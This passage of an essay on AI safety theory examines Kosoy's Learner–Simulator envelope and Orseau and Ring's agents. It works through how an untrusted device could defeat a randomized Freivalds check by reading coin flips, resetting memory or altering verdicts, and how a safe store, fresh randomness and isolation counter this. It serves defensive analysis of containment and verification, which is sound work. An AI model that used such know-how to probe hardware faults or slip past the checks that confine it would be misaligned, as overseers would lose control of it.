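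The criterion assumes a trustworthy Simulator and doesn't help a Learner find out whether it has one. Two copies of the Learner that have received the same reports are in the same position, even if one Simulator computed them and the other invented them. Kosoy raises a related difficulty about the envelope. The programs an agent seems to run there should really run somewhere in the physical world, but that may not be enough, because those runs might not have caused what the agent saw.

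Even with an honest Simulator, the Learner has to choose its experiments at random. Suppose it wants to know whether a program is right on a million inputs but can test only 1,000. If it chooses them by a fixed rule, it has to allow for the worst case, a program that is right on exactly those inputs and wrong on the rest. If it chooses them at random, a program that is wrong on 1 percent of the inputs has about a one in 23,000 chance of passing every test.

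This argument depends on ignoring unlikely events, which is difficult when there are many copies of the agent. Among a billion copies, about 43,000 would happen to draw samples that miss every error. Kosoy therefore uses a more forgiving measure of a policy μ:

forgiving loss of μ = the minimum, over all policies π, of [expected loss under π + d(π, μ)].

Here d is the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the example, a policy that never draws a misleading sample is about 0.00004 away from the real one, so misleading samples can add at most that much to the loss, however many copies there are.

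Kosoy argues that ignoring side effects is less dangerous in this design, because the Learner observes nothing of the outside world during training, so anything inside it would be unlikely to learn how to attack. That seems plausible for attacks that require knowledge of people or networks, but less convincing for faults in the Simulator's own hardware, which a program may be able to discover from inside by noticing wrong results.

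### Checking an unknown device

Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar device, sends it two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B, and receives a matrix C that should be their product. The agent applies Freivalds's check in exact arithmetic with 20 random vectors of zeros and ones, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one in a million. Neither Kosoy nor Orseau and Ring analyse this case, so the conclusions below are inferences from their models and the mathematics of the check.

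If the device can read the agent's random coin flips before it sends C, it can add an error that all 20 vectors miss. Each row of the error has 1,000 entries and must satisfy only 20 equations, so many nonzero errors would pass. Using enough vectors to exclude every error would take about three times as many multiplications as computing the product by the schoolbook method.

The agent can instead derive the vectors from a hash of A, B and C, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform. With 20 vectors, the device may then need only about a million private attempts to find a wrong product that passes. With 128 vectors, it would need about 2^128 attempts, and the check would still take only 38 percent as many multiplications as computing the product. This works only if the device has limited computing power, a strong assumption about an unfamiliar device. Recomputing the product works whatever information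 the device has, as does any check that needs no randomness, such as multiplying two claimed factors to verify a factorization.

If the device can alter the agent's memory, the agent needs a small store that the device can't reach. If the agent keeps the root of a Merkle tree there, it can detect changes to the data the tree covers, even when that data is stored elsewhere. Without a safe store, the device can change the agent's verdict from "reject" to "accept", even if the agent has redone the whole computation itself.

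A less powerful device might only be able to restore the agent's memory to an earlier state. If the agent generates its vectors from a stored seed, it will generate the same ones after a restoration, so the device can watch the first attempt, restore the memory and return a wrong product that passes the check. Orseau and Ring's deterministic agent has the same problem. If the agent instead draws fresh vectors from a source that the device can neither predict nor influence, the device will need about a million restorations on average to get a wrong product accepted. A counter in the safe store would reveal the first restoration.

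Random choices also make it harder for an agent to check its memory. A deterministic agent can sometimes expose a false memory by checking whether it would have taken the actions it remembers, but an agent that tosses coins can't repeat its choices. Orseau and Ring left open how such an agent could verify its history. The agent could record its coin tosses in the safe store, or a hash of them if space is short.

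If the device can affect the world while it computes, a correct C is no evidence that the run was harmless, because the device could also have run other code. The agent has to limit what the device can reach before the computation starts, for instance by disconnecting it from networks and restricting its power supply. Kosoy's assumption that most runs are harmless is easier to accept for an envelope that the agent's designers built and isolated than for a device the agent found.

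Isolation also protects the check. A device that can pick up signals from the agent's circuits may be able to read the random bits the agent uses in the check, and one that can disturb nearby memory may be able to change the result.
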